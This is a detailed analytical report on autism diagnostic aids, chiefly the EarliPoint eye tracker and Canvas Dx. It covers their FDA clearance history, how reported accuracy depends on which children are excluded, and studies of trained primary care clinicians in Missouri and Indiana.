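Medicaid's rules vary by state, and the 2026 CMS toolkit only advises the states. It recommends that a qualified, independent clinician confirm the diagnosis before comprehensive ABA starts. It says that a brief encounter or short telehealth assessment is not enough, and that a full evaluation may take 20 hours or more and should happen in person whenever possible. A doctor who relied mainly on Canvas Dx and a half-hour visit would fall far short of these recommendations.

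The toolkit also accepts diagnoses from paediatricians who are comfortable with the DSM-5 criteria. In a state that requires only a qualified clinician's diagnosis, a paediatrician could sign one that rests largely on the device. The paperwork would record a clinician's decision, and the insurer might never learn how much evidence independent of the device supported it. No study of Canvas Dx has measured how often this happens.

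Medicaid and the related children's insurance programme paid $10.1 billion for ABA in 2025, up from $1.94 billion in 2021. Audits in several states have found at least $198 million in improper payments for autism services, and CMS notes concerns about lax diagnosis and commercial pressure. It suggests that states look for unusual patterns of diagnosis and require clinicians to disclose any financial link with the therapy providers they refer to.

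CMS also describes an exception that could suit the device better. While a full evaluation is pending, some states may fund limited, temporary ABA if a clinician strongly suspects autism and the child is significantly impaired. A positive Canvas Dx result could help justify that suspicion. The child would get help sooner, and the specialist's later assessment could still correct a mistake.

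## EarliPoint and the widening of its permitted use

The EarliPoint device tracks where a child looks while watching videos of other children. Its maker, EarliTec Diagnostics, grew out of research at the Marcus Autism Center in Atlanta. The FDA has cleared the device four times. The first clearance, in 2022, covered specialist centres and toddlers aged 16 to 30 months. The latest, in March 2026, does not specify a setting and covers children until just before their eighth birthday.

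### From gaze to scores

The child sits in front of a screen while an operator, who needs no clinical training, runs the session from a separate module. A camera uses near-infrared light to record the child's gaze 120 times a second and is accurate to about half a degree. In the studies that produced the scoring method, children watched 14 scenes of social interaction lasting about 12 and a half minutes in total.

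*Development and Replication of Objective Measurements of Social Visual Engagement* explains how the developers turned these recordings into a score. They started with 719 toddlers, 333 of whom specialists had diagnosed as autistic. They mapped where the non-autistic children were looking throughout each video and kept the moments when most of them looked at roughly the same place, and more did so than would by chance. Among these, they looked for moments when most of the autistic children looked somewhere else, such as at a toy, a bright patch of colour or an object in the background. They built the diagnostic score from those moments.

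Scores usually fall between −30 and +30, and a score of zero or less counts as consistent with autism. The developers chose the cut-off that gave the best combined sensitivity and specificity in the first group, then tested it unchanged on 370 new children. Sensitivity fell slightly, from 81.9% to 80.6%, and specificity fell from 89.9% to 82.3%. Some drop is normal when a method is tested on children who were not in the group used to develop it.

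EarliPoint also reports three severity indices. To create them, the developers looked for moments when children's gaze correlated with their results on standard tests. The social disability index estimates a child's total score on the ADOS-2, the structured play observation. The verbal and nonverbal ability indices estimate results on the Mullen Scales, a developmental test for young children.

*Eye-Tracking-Based Measurement of Social Visual Engagement Compared With Expert Clinical Diagnosis* (2023), the main trial of the device in toddlers, found a correlation of magnitude 0.75 between the social index and ADOS-2 scores, and 0.65 between each of the other two indices and scores on the corresponding test. Squaring these figures shows that the social index accounts for 56% of the variation in test scores and the others for 42% each. Part of the remaining variation is measurement error in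 the standard tests, but an index still gives only a rough idea of how an individual child would score.

### Clearance by equivalence

EarliTec used the 510(k) route each time, in which a maker argues that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the maker must show that the differences raise no new kinds of question about safety or effectiveness and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The maker does not always need to run a new clinical trial.

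A device's intended use is its general purpose, here helping to diagnose autism in children. The indications for use are narrower and specify which patients and, sometimes, which users and settings. A maker can change the indications and still claim the same intended use. Each cleared version can serve as the predicate for the next, so a series of modest changes can produce a device very different from the one first authorised.

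| Clearance | Users and setting | Ages | Diagnostic output | Clinical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 (K213882) | Clinicians in specialised developmental disabilities centres | 16–30 months | Positive or negative | Trial with 475 toddlers |
| June 2023 (K230337) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Same trial |
| March 2025 (K243891) | "Qualified clinicians"; no setting named | Unchanged | Unchanged | Same trial |
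| March 2026 (K253442) | Unchanged from 2025 | 16–95 months | Positive, negative or borderline | Same trial, reanalysed, and a second with 589 older children |

EarliPoint's first predicate was Canvas Dx, which has no eye tracker. In its 2022 summary, reproduced by Innolitics, EarliTec argued that EarliPoint was substantially equivalent because it had higher sensitivity and specificity. The figures it used for Canvas Dx, 51.6% and 18.5%, count every child without a definite result as an error. EarliTec also emphasised that EarliPoint gave a definite answer for "each and every patient", while Canvas Dx did so for only 32%.

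EarliTec gave up that advantage in 2026 by adding a borderline result, and it left children with that result out of its accuracy figures. If it had counted them as errors, as it did for Canvas Dx, EarliPoint's sensitivity would be 69.0% and its specificity 65.6%. These are still far better than the Canvas Dx figures, though the two companies tested different groups of children.

The 2023 clearance covered a smaller, portable version. According to the summary on Innolitics, EarliTec compared the old and new eye trackers on adults and ran the toddlers' recordings through the new software, which produced the same diagnoses and indices. These tests are reasonable evidence for a hardware change when the users and patients stay the same.

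### The change of setting in 2025

EarliTec's 2025 application changed EarliPoint's permitted users and patients. It removed the restriction to specialised centres, replaced "clinicians" with "qualified clinicians" and described the patients as children at risk because a parent, caregiver or healthcare provider had raised concerns. The company submitted no new clinical data and, in the summary published by the FDA (2025), calls these changes "clarifications" that do not affect safety or effectiveness.

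The 2025 wording's reference to existing concerns clarifies that the clearance does not cover routine screening of all toddlers. However, the new wording no longer specifies a setting, so it permits uses that the earlier indications did not. A paediatrician in a small practice was outside the 2023 wording but could be within the 2025 wording if she counts as "qualified", a term the indications do not define.

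EarliTec filed the change as a Special 510(k), a shorter route for modifications to a company's own device. The supporting evidence was still the 2018–2019 trial at six specialist centres. The trial report, published 15 months after the first clearance, called for more evaluation of the test in routine *specialty* clinics. Eighteen months later, the FDA removed the setting from the device's permitted use without requiring a study in other settings.

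EarliTec ran a new trial for the 2026 clearance, and the FDA took five months to decide. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) also records that EarliPoint has no predetermined change control plan, so EarliTec, unlike Cognoa, has no advance permission to retrain its algorithm or change its thresholds.

### Which children the accuracy figures count

EarliTec's published sensitivity depends heavily on which children the company excluded. It left out a child if experts were no more than 80% sure of the diagnosis, or if the child's score fell in the new borderline range, above 0 and up to 3.

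| Children counted | Number | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **16 to 30 months** | | | |
| All children | 475 | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| Experts uncertain | 140 | 56.3% | 68.1% |
| Experts certain | 335 | 78.0% | 85.4% |
| Experts certain, borderline scores removed | 307 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| **31 to under 96 months** | | | |
| Experts certain, borderline counted as negative | 477 | 63.5% | 84.5% |
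| Experts certain, borderline scores removed | 369 | 77.1% | 78.6% |
| **Both age groups** | | | |
| Experts certain, borderline counted as negative | 812 | 69.0% | 84.9% |
| Experts certain, borderline scores removed | 676 | 80.2% | 81.3% |

Among toddlers, sensitivity rises from 71.0% to 84.8% with no improvement in the device. Among children whose diagnoses were certain, the device correctly identified 117 as autistic both before and after EarliTec introduced the borderline range. EarliTec got the 84.8% figure by dividing 117 by 138 children instead of 150.

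The borderline range could only raise sensitivity, because every child in it would have had a negative result under the old cut-off. Excluding these children removes missed cases but no correct positives. It also removes some correct negatives, so specificity falls.

The effect is larger among older children, 23% of whom had borderline scores, compared with 8% of toddlers. Of the 244 older autistic children with a certain diagnosis, 155 tested positive, 43 had borderline scores and 46 tested negative. The 77.1% sensitivity excludes the 43 borderline cases. The 63.5% figure includes them and is more useful to a parent who wants to know how often the test detects autism in children like these.

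The two trials assessed 1,064 children. Experts were uncertain about 252 of them, and another 136 had borderline scores. The pooled sensitivity (80.2%) and specificity (81.3%) are therefore based on the other 676 children, or 64% of the total.

EarliTec has reasons for both exclusions. In its 2026 summary on Innolitics, the company points out that the boundary between autism and other conditions is sometimes unclear, and that a child who scores close to the threshold may need more observation. Reporting a borderline result is more honest than giving a confident label based on a fraction of a point. When the expert's diagnosis is uncertain, a disagreement with the device does not show which is wrong. EarliTec also planned this exclusion. CenterWatch's *Dynamic Quantification of Social-Visual Engagement in Autism Spectrum Disorder (ASD)*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists "clinically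 certain" expert diagnosis as the comparison.

These are good reasons to report results for the certain cases separately, but not to expect the same performance in a clinic. A clinician can see that a result is borderline but cannot know beforehand whether a panel of experts would have been certain about the child. Leaving out the uncertain cases also makes the test's task easier, because those children had less distinct signs. Judging by average ADOS-2 totals in *Increasing access to early diagnosis and assessment of autism* (Klin, 2025), autistic and non-autistic toddlers differed by about 18 points when experts were certain and by only eight or nine when they were not.

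EarliTec also argues that its experts were unusually sure of their diagnoses. They were uncertain about 23.7% of children, compared with 40% in one earlier study and 29.5% in a study by Klaiman and colleagues. The second comparison is partly circular, because Klaiman and colleagues studied EarliPoint's own toddler trial. The pooled rate of 23.7% is lower because experts were uncertain about only 19% of the older group. Better procedures may explain that, but autism may also be easier to recognise at five than at two.

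The mix of children may also have raised the device's measured accuracy. CenterWatch's entry shows that the older children's trial accepted healthy volunteers and planned to enrol children with suspected autism or developmental delay and children without autism. The FDA cleared the device only for children who have raised concern. If many of the non-autistic participants had no developmental problems, the trial overstates how well the device distinguishes autism from other conditions. The trial also excluded children with known genetic disorders or uncontrolled seizures and those who could not manage up to 20 minutes of testing. It limited age at enrolment to 84 months, so it may have included few children in the last year of the age range the FDA cleared.

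The registration lists 929 participants, 340 more than the FDA summary. EarliTec may have used the extra 340 children to build the scoring method for this age group, since another copy of the registration, Power's *2a*, has the heading "Model Development". The difference does not mean that the company discarded unfavourable results.

### The meaning of a result outside a specialist centre

The effect of removing the setting can be estimated with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio compares how common a result is among autistic children with how common it is among non-autistic children. In the pooled data, 272 of 394 autistic children had a positive result, as did 63 of 418 non-autistic children:

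positive likelihood ratio = (272 ÷ 394) ÷ (63 ÷ 418) = 4.58

Multiplying the odds of autism before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result. In the trials, 48.5% of the children were autistic, so the odds before the test were 0.94 to 1. A positive result raises them to 4.32 to 1, a probability of 81%. In a clinic where only 20% of the children are autistic, the odds start at 0.25 to 1, and a positive result raises them to 1.15 to 1, a probability of 53%.

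The table applies the same calculation to each result. The middle row uses the share of autistic children in Cognoa's trial.

| Autistic children among those tested | Chance of autism after a positive result | After a borderline result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48.5% (EarliPoint trials) | 81% | 40% | 20% |
| 29% (Cognoa's trial) | 65% | 22% | 9% |
| 20% | 53% | 15% | 6% |

Negative results are more reliable, so the test might still help a paediatrician decide which children are less urgent. But a diagnosis based mainly on a positive result would be wrong for about one child in three in the middle row and nearly one in two in the bottom row.

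These estimates are probably optimistic, because they use only children whose diagnosis was certain. For all 475 toddlers, the positive likelihood ratio was 3.68, which gives a predictive value of 48% in a group where 20% are autistic. For the 140 toddlers with uncertain diagnoses, the ratio was 1.8. The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same outside specialist centres, which no published trial of EarliPoint has tested.

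The 2026 summary contains an error that makes the device look more reassuring for older children than it is. It gives a negative likelihood ratio of 0.18, with a confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.27, exactly the same as for toddlers. The counts in the same document produce a different answer:

negative likelihood ratio = (46 ÷ 244) ÷ (132 ÷ 233) = 0.33

Someone probably copied the toddlers' figure of 0.18 into the column for older children. The pooled ratio is correctly given as 0.26, which would be impossible if both age groups had a ratio of 0.18. If the printed figure were right, about 16% of the older children who tested negative in the trial would have been autistic. The actual share was 26% (46 of 178).

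EarliTec also overstates how informative a borderline result is. The pooled likelihood ratio for that result is 0.72, and for toddlers it is 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.45 to 1.89. A ratio of 1 would leave the chance of autism unchanged. The company argues that because the intervals for the three results do not overlap, borderline children have a "distinct profile" and are not a blend of positive and negative cases. But a blend would also have a ratio between the other two. The advice to assess these children further is sound, mainly because a borderline result gives the clinician so little information.

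### The case for wider use

Ami Klin, who directs the Marcus Autism Center and invented the technology with Warren Jones, bases his case for it on access. In his slides, he calls expert assessment the "gold standard" but says most families cannot get it. He compares the four to eight hours it takes with 12 minutes of eye tracking. He also says the standard is sometimes "silverish" because experts can be unsure of a diagnosis. Klin and Jones hold patents on the technology and shares in EarliTec. Children's Healthcare of Atlanta, the non-profit hospital group that runs the centre, owns most of the company.

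A device used only in specialist centres can do little to shorten the wait for an appointment at one. In The Transmitter's *Tablet-based tool to spot autism validated in two studies* (2023), Klin said he hoped other trained people could use EarliPoint to help with diagnosis. Clinicians need only an hour of training to use it. He also said that the tool should "supplement informed and experienced clinical judgment", not replace experts. The original indications made such judgment likely by specifying the setting, but since 2025 it has depended on how each clinic interprets "qualified".

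The comparison of 12 minutes with several hours is limited in a similar way, because EarliPoint's trials, like Cognoa's trial, compared the device alone with the experts. They did not test whether a less experienced clinician with a short appointment and eye tracking results would reach the same diagnosis as the experts.

Another argument for an objective test, that it is fairer, remains unproven for eye tracking. The developers reported that clinicians diagnosed autism more often in Hispanic and Black children than in other groups, and that the tool showed no bias. Yet EarliTec acknowledged in its 2022 summary "evidence of EarliPoint device performance differences" by sex and by race or ethnicity. A higher rate of diagnosis in one group also does not prove that clinicians were biased, because families face different obstacles to referral and perhaps only children with more obvious signs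 reach a specialist centre.

### Objections from other researchers

Geraldine Dawson, who directs Duke University's autism centre, called the 2023 trial a significant step forward. But in PsychiatryOnline's *Eye Tracking Correlates With Clinical Assessments of Autism, Study Shows* (2023), she said the trial could not show whether the test makes diagnosis more certain. Researchers would need to follow children with uncertain diagnoses and see whether adding the test better predicts which of them later receive an autism diagnosis. Such a study would cover children like the 252 missing from EarliPoint's pooled figures, and it would not treat an expert's uncertain first opinion as the correct answer.

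Nadja Ging-Jehli, a computational psychiatry researcher at Brown University, raised the more basic problem that a young child may ignore a video for many reasons, including the room, whether a parent is present and what adults have said beforehand. She wanted a standard protocol and setting, and a clearer theory of what gaze measures. EarliPoint's fixed videos and automatic quality checks address part of this objection, and the trial obtained usable recordings from 95% of toddlers. However, a usable recording may still be atypical, and a busy general practice may be harder to control than a research centre.

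Lonnie Zwaigenbaum, a paediatrics professor at the University of Alberta, told The Transmitter that established tests perform better, citing the ADOS Toddler Module, whose sensitivity and specificity range from 80% to 90%. The comparison somewhat favours the ADOS because researchers judge it against diagnoses that clinicians often made using its results, an advantage EarliPoint does not have. Zwaigenbaum acknowledged that eye tracking is easier to administer and requires no specialist clinical training.

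Evidence from ordinary use may follow. AUCD's *Real-world performance of an eye-tracking-based diagnostic aid for autism spectrum disorder* describes a study of records from five clinical sites between August 2023 and November 2025. AUCD, an American association of university disability centres, lists the paper as submitted to a journal but does not name the FDA-cleared device or give any results. The study will be more useful if the sites include non-specialist clinics and if the clinicians made their diagnoses before seeing the device's output.

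### From diagnosis to tracking treatment

The company already markets its device for more than diagnosis. In a sales sheet, *FDA-Cleared Autism Assessment Technology* (2025), EarliPoint tells providers they can use the device to attract new patients and track how well treatment works. The company, now called EarliPoint Health, later added a feature that turns a child's results into a profile of skills. It promotes this feature for planning treatment and monitoring progress (EarliPoint Health, 2026).

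The indications mention "diagnosis and assessment", and a company could argue that measuring a child again after therapy is a form of assessment. But the accuracy trials compared the device with experts at only one point in each child's life. A measure of progress must also detect real change, and scores must not improve just because children have seen the videos before, as the researcher Frazier explains in The Transmitter's *Looking at eye tracking's potential for clinical trials*. EarliTec's repeatability study found that the device itself contributed little to the variation in results. This is part of the evidence needed, but it does not show that a higher score after six months of therapy means the child has gained social skills. A separate trial is examining whether the indices respond to treatment.

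Tracking treatment also creates a conflict of interest if the clinic that runs the test sells the therapy. A positive result can bring in a patient, and the clinic can use a rising index to justify more sessions. An independent diagnosis and a separate measure of everyday skills would protect families better than a second score from the same device.

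## ECHO Autism and the training of primary care clinicians to diagnose

Canvas Dx and EarliPoint are both meant for clinicians who can interpret a result and overrule it, but neither authorisation defines how much training that takes. ECHO Autism, a training programme at the University of Missouri, teaches paediatricians, family doctors and nurse practitioners to diagnose autism in young children with clear signs and to refer less clear cases to a specialist. In 2022 and 2023, seven doctors who had completed the programme tried Canvas Dx in their own practices.

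### The course and its observation tool

ECHO stands for Extension for Community Health Outcomes, a teaching method that connects local clinicians with specialists by video. The Missouri team began its autism programme in 2015 and added training in diagnosis the following year, as Sohl, Kilian and colleagues explain in *Feasibility and Impact of Integrating an Artificial Intelligence–Based Diagnosis Aid for Autism* (2022). The diagnostic training has three parts:

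- a two-day course, in person, on interviewing parents and on using the Screening Tool for Autism in Toddlers and Young Children (STAT)
- a reliability check, in which the clinician's STAT scores must agree with those of a certified trainer
- 90-minute video sessions twice a month, in which clinicians present their own patients to specialists and discuss the diagnosis

The STAT takes about 20 minutes, during which the clinician does 12 activities with the child and scores what the child does. The activities cover play, requesting, imitation and directing another person's attention. Its developers chose the cutoff score by comparing two-year-olds with autism to two-year-olds at a similar developmental level with other disorders, according to *Psychometric properties of the STAT for early autism screening* (2004). VCHIP (2025), a child health programme at the University of Vermont, reports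 a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 86% in a separate validation sample.

The developers designed the STAT as a second-stage screening test for children aged 24 to 36 months who had already raised concern. According to VCHIP's training material, a specialist makes the final diagnosis. ECHO Autism instead uses the STAT as the structured observation to support a primary care diagnosis, which is scope creep even though no AI is involved. Emory University's *ECHO Autism* also gives the programme's age range as 14 to 48 months, wider than the test's original range. The programme limits the risk by adding a full interview and specialist advice, and by restricting its clinicians to straightforward cases.

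The training is demanding for a busy practice. Emory University's *A Year in Review* describes a Georgia group that started in 2025 with 19 clinicians, nearly all from areas short of health professionals. Sixteen passed the reliability check and 15 finished the year. Together they completed 68 diagnostic evaluations, 42 of them with advice from the specialist panel. That is four to five evaluations per clinician who finished, which is little practice for a judgement that specialists make every week. The group still used the STAT, more than two years after the Canvas Dx study ended.

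### Gains in confidence and in accuracy

In *ECHO Autism STAT*, Mazurek, Curran and colleagues (2019) reported that clinicians' practice and confidence improved in a pilot of the diagnostic course. Eighteen clinicians took part for a year, and afterwards 73% said they accepted referrals for autism evaluations. Their patients reached services two to six months sooner than children on the usual route.

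A randomised trial of the wider programme gives reason for caution about results like these, because clinicians became more confident without measurably changing their practice. In *Effectiveness of the Extension for Community Health Outcomes Model* (Mazurek, Parker and colleagues, 2020), ten medical centres taught 148 clinicians in groups with randomly assigned starting dates. After twelve two-hour sessions, confidence scores had risen by 29% and knowledge scores by 9%, but medical records showed no significant change in how often the clinicians screened for autism or how they managed autistic children's other conditions. The trial did not cover the STAT course, so it cannot show whether that course improves diagnosis.

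There is less evidence on accuracy. Schieltz, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Autism diagnosis agreement between primary care physicians/practitioners and experts*, compared clinicians who had completed the STAT training with the programme's own experts. The clinicians reached the top agreement score on the diagnosis in 94% of clear cases and 84% of more complex ones. Agreement on which DSM-5 symptoms the child had was lower, at 87% in clear cases and 66% in complex ones. In complex cases, clinicians may therefore reach the same diagnosis as the experts for partly different reasons.

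*You may not need a specialist to diagnose ASD* (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2023) describes a stricter test, in which an autism centre fully evaluated 20 children whom ECHO-trained clinicians had diagnosed with autism and confirmed 19 of the diagnoses. The result is encouraging, but the study included no children whom the clinicians had judged not autistic, so it could not detect missed cases. Missed cases were the main weakness of the paediatricians Penner and colleagues studied in Toronto.

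### Canvas Dx in place of the STAT

*Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* describes how ECHO-trained doctors used Canvas Dx. At the first visit, which averaged 45 minutes, the doctor observed the child, took a history and interviewed the parent about the DSM-5 criteria. The parent, Cognoa's video analysts and the doctor then each supplied one of the three sets of answers the device uses. At a second visit, the doctor combined the device's result with their own findings and gave the family a diagnosis.

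Canvas Dx replaced the STAT, which changed the doctor's part in the assessment. With the STAT, she sets up each activity herself and watches how the child responds. With Canvas Dx, she fills in a short questionnaire from what she has seen and heard, while someone she has never met scores home videos of the child. The videos can show things that a child would not do in a surgery, and the device accepts children up to six, including some who are too old for the STAT. But the doctor no longer has her own structured observation to compare with the software's result.

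Under the 2022 protocol, doctors would carry out their usual ECHO evaluation and also prescribe Canvas Dx. If every child had received both, the researchers could have compared the STAT and Canvas Dx on the same children. But the published report describes the device as a substitute and gives no STAT results.

The questionnaire took doctors a little over six minutes on average, compared with 20 for the STAT. But only three of the seven doctors agreed that the device saved them time overall, while two disagreed and two were unsure. Four said it added information to their own impression. Six named technology as a barrier, and some found the parents' videos uninformative. When the device's result was indeterminate, four were unlikely to recommend using it in place of further direct observation.

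Cognoa sponsored the study and paid for the devices. Three authors were Cognoa employees with stock options, and Kristin Sohl of ECHO Autism had received consulting fees from the company before the study began. An outside party completed the first analysis of the data before the leaders of either organisation had access to the results. That protects against selective analysis but cannot make up for a comparison missing from the study's design.

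### Where the saved time came from

Of 109 children who enrolled, 80 completed the study. They received a diagnosis an average of 39 days after enrolment, and half received one within 14 days. The researchers calculated that this average was 141 to 225 days shorter than the wait at Missouri's specialist centres, which was 180 days for children under five and 264 for older children.

These figures cover different parts of the wait. The specialist figures are averages of two years' median waits for a first appointment. They leave out the time from that appointment to a diagnosis, which understates the time saved. The study's figure starts at enrolment, when the clinic had already scheduled an appointment with a trained doctor. It leaves out some of the wait for that doctor, which overstates the time saved, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of five months or more.

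The comparison still cannot show that Canvas Dx saved time, because every child in the study saw an ECHO-trained doctor and every child got the device. The training alone would have kept these families off the specialist waiting list, as it had in the 2019 pilot. The device may even have delayed some diagnoses, because it requires a parent to film the child, an analyst to watch the videos and the family to come back, whereas a doctor can score the STAT during the visit. To measure the device's effect on waiting times, researchers would need to assign children at random to trained doctors with and without it.

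Training the doctors to diagnose autism allowed families to benefit from local assessment. Families travelled an average of 52 miles to the doctor, compared with 97 to the nearest specialist centre, and 50 of the 54 parents who answered the question were satisfied with the evaluation.

### Why 42 matches out of 42 prove little

The device gave a positive or negative result for 42 of the 80 children (52.5%), and the doctor's diagnosis agreed every time.

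| Device result | Doctor diagnosed autism | Doctor ruled out autism | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Negative | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Indeterminate | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| All | 48 | 32 | 80 |

The paper reports this as 100% sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. But the reference standard was the diagnosis of the doctor who used the device. She interviewed the parent and formed an impression, answered the questionnaire that supplies one of the device's three inputs, saw the result and then made the diagnosis. If she already suspected autism, her answers made a positive result more likely, and that result then supported her suspicion. If a wrong result changed her mind, the study would also have counted it as a match.

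Such complete agreement has at least three possible explanations: the device was right, the doctors deferred to it, or the children with definite results had obvious signs. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it could have if the doctors had recorded a diagnosis before seeing the device's result and independent experts had then assessed the children.

The specificity figure is based on two children, the only ones of the 32 without autism to receive a negative result. With a sample that small, the true specificity could be anywhere from 16% to 100%. The absence of false positives is also unsurprising. In Cognoa's main trial, the device gave a positive result to 15 of 303 non-autistic children, or about 5%. At that rate, a group of 32 would have no false positives about one time in five.

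The device was much better at confirming autism than at ruling it out. It gave a positive result for 83% of the autistic children, compared with 52% in the main trial. These children may have had clearer signs, or trained doctors may have given more informative answers to the questionnaire. For children who were not autistic, the result was usually "indeterminate", so the doctor had to rule out autism without the device's help.

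The doctors nevertheless diagnosed all 80 children, including the 38 for whom the device returned no result, which shows how much of the work still depended on their skill. Diagnosing every child also went beyond the programme's original purpose, which was to diagnose clear cases and refer complex ones. No specialist checked how often the doctors were right. The protocol recommended that later studies test the device with clinicians who have not taken the course, a group that includes most of the primary care clinicians to whom Cognoa markets Canvas Dx.

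The paper also states that the STAT predicts autism much less accurately than the device because it cannot abstain. The figures are not comparable, because the device's 100% covers about half the children and relies on a doctor who had seen the device's result. In Indiana, independent experts have tested the STAT on every child in a group.

### Indiana's evaluation hubs

Since 2012, Indiana University School of Medicine has trained primary care clinicians in a statewide network of Early Autism Evaluation hubs to evaluate children for autism. A hub clinician takes a developmental history, interviews the parent about the DSM-5 criteria, examines the child and gives the STAT, according to *Tactile hypo‐responsivity in autism*. *A Statewide Tiered System for Screening and Diagnosis of Autism Spectrum Disorder* (McNally Keehn, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2020) reports that the network had evaluated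 more than 2,000 children by 2020.

The Indiana team then tested the clinicians' accuracy by having experts re-evaluate 126 children aged 14 to 48 months without knowing the hub's conclusion. The experts reached the same conclusion for 103 of them (82%). Based on the published percentages, the clinicians missed 17 autistic children and wrongly diagnosed six others with autism. The clinicians mainly had trouble telling autism from global developmental delay, and the autistic children they missed had milder impairments than those they identified.

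The results are only slightly better than those of the Toronto paediatricians.

| | Toronto, mostly without extra training | Indiana, trained hub clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 106 | 126 |
| Autistic, according to experts | 68% | 73% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 82% |
| Specificity | 79% | 82% |
| Autism diagnoses that experts confirmed | 89% | 93% |
| Decisions to rule autism out that experts confirmed | 60% | 62% |

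The two groups of children differed in age and background, and the difference in overall agreement, 76% against 82%, is small enough to be due to chance, so the comparison does not show that training is useless. But training may increase clinicians' willingness to diagnose more than their accuracy. In both places, primary care clinicians were usually right when they diagnosed autism, but experts overturned nearly four in ten of their decisions to rule it out.

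*Personalized Lifespan Approach to Autism Assessment*, a framework by researchers from the Ontario and Indiana teams, argues that many young children with obvious signs of autism do not need a full specialist evaluation. The teams' data support this for positive diagnoses. Families who are still concerned after a negative diagnosis have good reason to ask for a specialist.

The Indiana researchers also tested the STAT itself, in 130 children. It agreed with the experts in 78% of cases and with the hub clinician in 86%, and all three agreed in 73%. In about 13% of cases, the clinician and the STAT agreed with each other but not with the experts. Where the clinician and the STAT differed, the clinician agreed with the experts in roughly nine cases out of 14. The clinicians knew the STAT score when they made their diagnoses, so some of the shared errors may come from trusting it too much. Others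 probably involve children who are hard for anyone to classify in a short visit. A second tool is most useful if it catches these shared errors, and it can do that only if it uses different evidence.

### Adding eye tracking to the clinician's judgement

Eye tracking might supply such evidence. *Eye-Tracking Biomarkers and Autism Diagnosis in Primary Care* reports a test of it in the Indiana hubs. Clinicians first recorded a diagnosis for each child and how certain they were of it. Within 16 weeks, a research team visited the hub to track the child's eye movements and make the reference diagnosis. The team obtained usable recordings from 146 children, 102 of whom were autistic.

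The children completed five short tasks. Six measures distinguished autistic from non-autistic children, including the share of time a child spent looking at a nonsocial video instead of a social one (46% for autistic children and 22% for the others) and how quickly and strongly the pupils reacted to light. For each measure, the researchers chose a cutoff that about 5% of non-autistic children would cross. A child who crossed any of the six cutoffs counted as positive.

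Using six measures instead of one produces more false positives, because a child can cross any of six cutoffs. If the measures were independent and each cutoff had 95% specificity, 0.95⁶, or 74%, of non-autistic children would cross none of them. The actual specificity was 77% and the sensitivity was 78%, so eye tracking alone was about as accurate as the clinicians. It became more useful when the researchers used a decision tree to combine it with the clinicians' diagnosis and certainty. The counts below are derived from the tree's branches.

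| Clinician's diagnosis | Eye tracking | Children | Autistic, according to experts | Decision under the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | Positive | 57 | 57 | Diagnose autism |
| Autism, certain | Negative | 15 | 12 | Diagnose autism |
| Autism, uncertain | Negative | 7 | 2 | Refer |
| Not autism | Two or more positive measures | 10 | 10 | Diagnose autism |
| Not autism, uncertain | One positive measure | 10 | 9 | Diagnose autism |
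| Not autism, certain | One positive measure | 12 | 3 | Refer |
| Not autism | Negative | 35 | 9 | Rule out autism |

The experts always agreed when the clinician and the eye tracker both indicated autism, but they also diagnosed autism in about one in four of the children whom both had indicated were not autistic.

The clinicians alone had identified 71 of the 102 autistic children and wrongly diagnosed autism in eight of the 44 others. Their sensitivity (70%) was lower than in the study of 126 children, possibly because the eye-tracking analysis included children whom the earlier analysis left out. The tree identified 88 of the autistic children and wrongly diagnosed autism in four of the others. It also referred 19 children to a specialist, 14 of whom were not autistic.

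The published sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 87% cover only the 127 children who were not referred. With the referred children counted, the tree still found 86% of all the autistic children, substantially more than the clinicians alone. However, it correctly ruled out autism in only 26 of the 44 non-autistic children, compared with 36 for the clinicians. The tree produced more accurate positive diagnoses but also more referrals.

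These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the cutoffs and built the tree on the same children. As a check, they refitted the tree five times, each time on four-fifths of the children, and tested it on the rest. Three of the five attempts produced the same tree, and it performed nearly as well on the children left out. This check is useful, but it doesn't replace testing the tree on new patients. Some tasks produced usable data from only half the children, and the researchers treated missing measures as normal.

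The design is nevertheless much more informative than that of the Canvas Dx study. The clinicians settled on their diagnoses before anyone had an eye-tracking result, and separate experts supplied the reference diagnosis. Each of the six eye-tracking measures still helped predict the experts' diagnosis after the researchers accounted for the clinician's opinion and certainty. This is direct evidence that the recordings contained information the clinician lacked.

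The study could not show how clinicians would respond to that information, because they never saw it. Following the tree would give an autism diagnosis to 20 children whom a clinician had judged not autistic, and 19 of those diagnoses would be correct. Changing this many diagnoses would go beyond aiding clinicians, unless they reconsidered the cases and agreed.

Medical Xpress (2024) reported that the researchers planned a large replication using AI, followed by a clinical trial during real evaluations. Riley Children's Foundation's *Innovation that Strengthens Access and Accuracy at Early Autism Evaluation Hubs* (2026) describes a 15-minute test and decision-support software that guides the clinician during the visit. The foundation, which helps fund the hubs, gives no accuracy figures from new children. A trial of the finished software should record the clinician's diagnosis before and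 after she sees its advice.

### AI as a trainer of assessors

Software could also train clinicians instead of assessing their patients. A chatbot could play a worried parent while a trainee practises the DSM-5 interview. A program could compare a trainee's STAT scores for a recorded session with experts' scores and show which items she misjudged. Clinicians who see few autistic children could use such recordings to keep their scoring reliable between cases. Trainees could make mistakes without harming a child, and a clinician in a rural surgery would not have to wait for a trainer.

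In autism, the evidence so far concerns teaching by humans. In Shanghai's Jiading district, hospital experts taught staff at 13 community health centres to screen toddlers and returned a month later to supervise them. *Application of video feedback in assessment skills training* reports on using video feedback with such staff. Their task was first-stage screening, which is much simpler than a diagnostic assessment. Software that scored the recordings would still be a natural next step.

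Small studies of other medical interviews suggest that automated feedback can help trainees. Brügge and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 21 medical students to take histories from a chatbot patient with or without AI feedback. Those who received feedback did better in later simulated conversations. However, a chatbot playing a parent gives only verbal answers, while much of an autism assessment consists of observing a toddler's play, gaze and silences.

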